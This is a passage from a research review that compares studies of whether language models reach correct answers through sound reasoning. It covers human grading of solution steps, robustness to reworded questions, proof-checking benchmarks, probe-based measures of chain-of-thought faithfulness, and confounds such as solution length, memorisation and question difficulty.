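The relevant studies include three discussed earlier, which are the human checks by Zheng and colleagues and by Yu Wang's group, and Advani's audit by model judges. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still answer correctly when a question is reworded. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduced the ProofGrid benchmark. ProofGrid and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) both test models on judging proofs, and compare how often the verdict is right with how often the reasons are right too.

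| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve Llama and Qwen models, 1.5B to 72B | Mathematics, four levels | Right answers with a wrong step, marked by people | No clear change with size |
| Yu Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-70B | AIME | Right answers with flawed steps, marked by people | Higher in the larger model |
| Advani | Three models, 7B to 8B | GSM8K, ARC, HotpotQA | Right answers with flawed steps, marked by models | Highest in Qwen-2.5-7B, a relatively strong model |
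| Faghih and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | GSM8K | Right answers lost on rewording | Falls up to 4B, then levels off |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Checking formal proofs | Extra score when a bare verdict is enough | Large in both, but neither is small |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | Large models of 2026 | Checking written proofs | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | No simple link with strength |

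Almost all of this evidence concerns how well the reasoning supports correct answers. Faghih and colleagues applied voting to the models' answers but did not grade the reasoning steps. Yu Wang's group graded the steps but compared these two models without voting.

### When people grade the steps

Zheng and colleagues plotted the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning for each of their twelve models. No model had a notably higher share than the others. A large drop with model size should have been visible, but a moderate one would have been easy to miss. The 500 right answers on Omni-MATH came from eight models, or about 63 each. If the true share were near 50%, two models would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The comparison also doesn't cover very small models on olympiad problems, because the researchers left both 1.5-billion-parameter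 models out of those sets.

Yu Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference, in favour of a smaller model. On the AIME, general-purpose models had a higher share of right answers with flawed reasoning than models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than 40 times as many parameters. The researchers attributed this mainly to skipped steps and logical errors in the Llama model's solutions.

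In one of those solutions, a large model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the correct answer without calculating anything. The problem defines Sₙ as the number of elements shared by two equal-sized subsets of the numbers 1 to n, added up over all such pairs. The solver must write S₂₀₂₂ / S₂₀₂₁ as a fraction in lowest terms, add the numerator and denominator, and give the last three digits of the result. The model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Understand the problem", each describing what it would do next, and then gave 245. A real solution needs a formula such as Sₙ = n × C(2n − 2, n − 1), but the model never wrote one down.

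The models in this comparison differ in both training and size, so it can't isolate the effect of either. If the difference is real, it shows that a small model with the right training can reach its right answers through sound reasoning more often than a much larger one. But the small model's result is based on only 25 right answers, four of which had flawed reasoning.

### Right answers that do not survive rewording

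Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question, then discarded versions that were too close to the original or seemed to change its meaning. This left an average of about eight new wordings per GSM8K question. Each model answered every wording once with greedy decoding, and they took the majority result. They counted a right answer as lost if the model was right on the original wording but the majority result was wrong.

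The table gives the results on GSM8K for six sizes of Qwen3, with its long reasoning mode off and on:

| Size | Accuracy, mode off | Right answers lost | Accuracy, mode on | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 16.0% | 84.0% | 7.6% |
| 1.7B | 83.1% | 7.9% | 90.5% | 4.3% |
| 4B | 90.8% | 3.2% | 95.2% | 2.5% |
| 8B | 93.2% | 3.5% | 95.9% | 2.2% |
| 14B | 94.6% | 2.5% | 95.5% | 2.5% |
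| 32B | 94.2% | 3.2% | 95.4% | 2.5% |

Larger models lost fewer right answers, at least up to 4 billion parameters, but the losses followed accuracy more closely than size. The 0.6B model with reasoning on, the 1.7B model with it off and Llama-3.1-8B all scored between 83% and 85% on the original wording. They lost 7.6%, 7.9% and 6.9% of their right answers, differences within sampling error. Turning reasoning on in the 0.6B model reduced its losses about as much as nearly tripling its size did.

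A right answer that is lost after rewording isn't necessarily a lucky one, since a long valid derivation can also fail on the next attempt. The rewording test can also rank models differently than step grading does. Advani's judges flagged slightly more of Qwen-2.5-7B's right answers on GSM8K than of Llama-3-8B's. In the rewording test, Qwen-2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama-3-8B (91.0% against 77.8%) and lost a smaller share of its right answers (4.6% against 10.9%). The rewording result is more believable because there are serious doubts about Advani's judges, though it measures something different.

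The same data also show a gain from voting across different wordings instead of repeated samples. With reasoning off, the majority answer was more accurate than the average wording by 2.0 points for the 0.6B model, 5.1 points for the 4B model and 3.5 points for the 32B model. A second set of voted accuracies in the paper's appendix implies gains of 4.4, 6.0 and 3.5 points for these models. Of the six models, the 4B model gained the most in both sets. The smallest model had the most errors to correct, but its most common answer was wrong on many questions, so voting could not help there.

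### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

ProofGrid uses a program to check models' work on formal proofs, so the scores don't depend on a human or model judge. On one of the proof-checking tasks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 0.23 under strict scoring. When they only had to give a correct yes-or-no verdict, GPT-4o scored 0.51 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.46. If about half the proofs were valid, guessing the verdicts at random would do about as well as either model.

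Larger gains for weaker models do not by themselves show that those models rely more on luck. A model that scores 0.95 under strict scoring can gain at most 0.05, even if all its extra right verdicts are guesses. The share of right verdicts that fail the strict test is a better comparison. If every answer that passes the strict test also has the right verdict, that share is 55% for GPT-4o and 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

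Arkoudas and Batzoglou also show that models with similar scores on final answers can differ widely in their ability to write proofs. On the competition problems of MATH-500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91%. On writing formal proofs in simple logic, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. Some of this gap may come from handling the notation, since a model can plan a proof well and still write it out badly.

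*AdvancedMathBench* applies a similar test to newer models and ordinary written proofs. GLM-5.2 correctly rejected 66.9% of the invalid proofs, but only 51.5% for reasons that matched the experts', so about 23% of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 37.9% and 35.0%, so only 8% of its correct rejections had such reasons, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs. A model can have a low share of lucky verdicts because it rejects a proof only when the error is obvious, so this share needs to be read alongside the number of errors caught.

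### Faithfulness can run the other way

More capable models can answer more questions without written steps, so they may write valid chains that do little to produce the answer. Bentham and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, with unfaithfulness rising alongside accuracy, but part of it came from their correction for models' tendency to favor certain answer letters.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked inside the models instead of relying only on their answers. They compared what a model's text had disclosed at each point with what its internal activity already indicated:

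1. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the final answer from an unfinished chain.
2. They gave the same unfinished text to another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which named the answer that the text had settled on, or said that there was none yet.
3. They compared how often each prediction matched the final answer as the chain went on.

When the probe is far ahead of the text reader, the model already contains the answer but the text has not revealed it. The researchers call the reasoning that follows "performative."

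Boppana and colleagues ran this comparison on the 671-billion-parameter R1 and on four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a four-option general-knowledge test. The probe was accurate almost from the start for R1, but for the 1.5B model it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The gap between the probe and the text reader was smaller in the smaller models, especially early in the chain, and the researchers suggest that these models' chains are more faithful.

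The trend is not smooth. The probes did about equally well on the 7B, 14B and 32B models, and R1's text caught up with its probe faster than the smaller models' text did. R1 differs from the others in design and training as well as size.

Difficulty may explain much of the pattern. Boppana and colleagues also measured how differently the two accuracies rose over a chain, with a score near zero meaning that they rose together. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a much harder science test, so its reasoning looked performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. A question that is easy for R1 can be hard for a 1.5B model, whose reasoning would then look genuine for the same reason.

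A chain can closely track the model's internal state and still be full of errors, so the result doesn't show that the small model's steps are valid. It does have some bearing on voting, because if a small model has not settled on an answer before it starts writing, its chains have a real chance of reaching different answers, which makes their agreement better evidence.

### What else changes with size

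Any measure that counts a solution as flawed when it has even one wrong step penalizes longer solutions. Suppose two models each get 2% of their steps wrong, and none of these errors makes the final answer wrong. If one writes five steps and the other twenty, 10% of the first model's solutions are flawed and 33% of the second's. The second model looks much worse, although its steps are just as reliable. Length also affects Advani's average score, although that score works differently.

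Memorized answers could raise the share of lucky answers in large models. Llama-3.1-70B gave the correct answer to an AIME problem, 245, without showing any reasoning. This is hard to explain as a blind guess, which would be right only once in a thousand tries on the AIME. The published answer may have been in the model's training data, though Yu Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Rewording questions is an imperfect test of memorisation. A memorised question should be harder in new words, and every size of Qwen3 scored lower on the reworded GSM8K questions, by 4.4 to 6.3 points on average with reasoning off. Human annotators confirmed that only 92.4% of the GSM8K rewordings they checked asked the same thing as the original, so faulty rewordings could account for most of the drop. That would also explain why the drop was so similar at every size. Faghih and colleagues add that the models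 often got a reworded question right after failing the original, which memory of the original wording cannot explain.

When models score near the maximum, a test can no longer separate them. With reasoning on, every Qwen3 model from 4B upwards scored between 95% and 96% on GSM8K and lost only 20 to 23 right answers. About two dozen questions with faulty rewordings or wrong reference answers would be enough to hide any further fall in the number lost.

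### Matching questions by accuracy

The hardest confound to avoid is how difficult the questions are for each model. If right answers are more often lucky on questions that a model usually gets wrong, a small model will have a higher share of lucky right answers than a large one on almost any test, simply because more of the questions are hard for it.

In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions. For each model, the rows group the questions by how often a single chain is right, so a question can fall in different rows for the two models. Within each row, a right answer from either model is equally likely to be lucky.

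| Single-sample accuracy on the question | Lucky share of right chains | Questions, small model | Questions, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 20 | 70 |
| 50% | 30% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 60% | 40 | 10 |

With one chain per question, the small model gets 43 right on average and the large one gets 77.5. Luck accounts for 22% of the small model's right answers and 9% of the large model's. This whole difference comes from the mix of questions, so comparing the models row by row would show no difference.

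If, with many votes, both models in this example get every question in the first two rows right and every question in the last row wrong, the small model rises from 43 to 60 right answers and the large one from 77.5 to 90. Because voting leaves the lucky share on each question unchanged, lucky right answers rise from 9.4 to 13 for the small model and from 6.9 to 9.5 for the large one. Luck therefore accounts for about 21% of the net gain in both models. A higher lucky share in small models' single answers would not, on its own, show that luck accounts for more of their voting gains.

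To run the comparison on real models, researchers could draw 64 chains per question from each model and record the share that reach the right answer. They would sort the questions into bands by that share, pick the same number of questions from each band for each model, and grade the steps of one randomly chosen chain with a right answer per question. The bands would have to be wide because 64 chains give an accuracy near 50% only to within about 12 points. The middle bands matter most because voting adds most of its right answers there.

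Comparing models on questions that each gets right equally often controls for difficulty relative to the model, but the questions themselves can still differ. A small model might get half its chains right on school arithmetic, while a large one does so only on olympiad problems, which need longer solutions with more places to make mistakes. Researchers could avoid this by also comparing the models on questions that both get right about half the time. Such questions would probably be unusual for at least one of the models, so the two comparisons are more convincing together than either alone.
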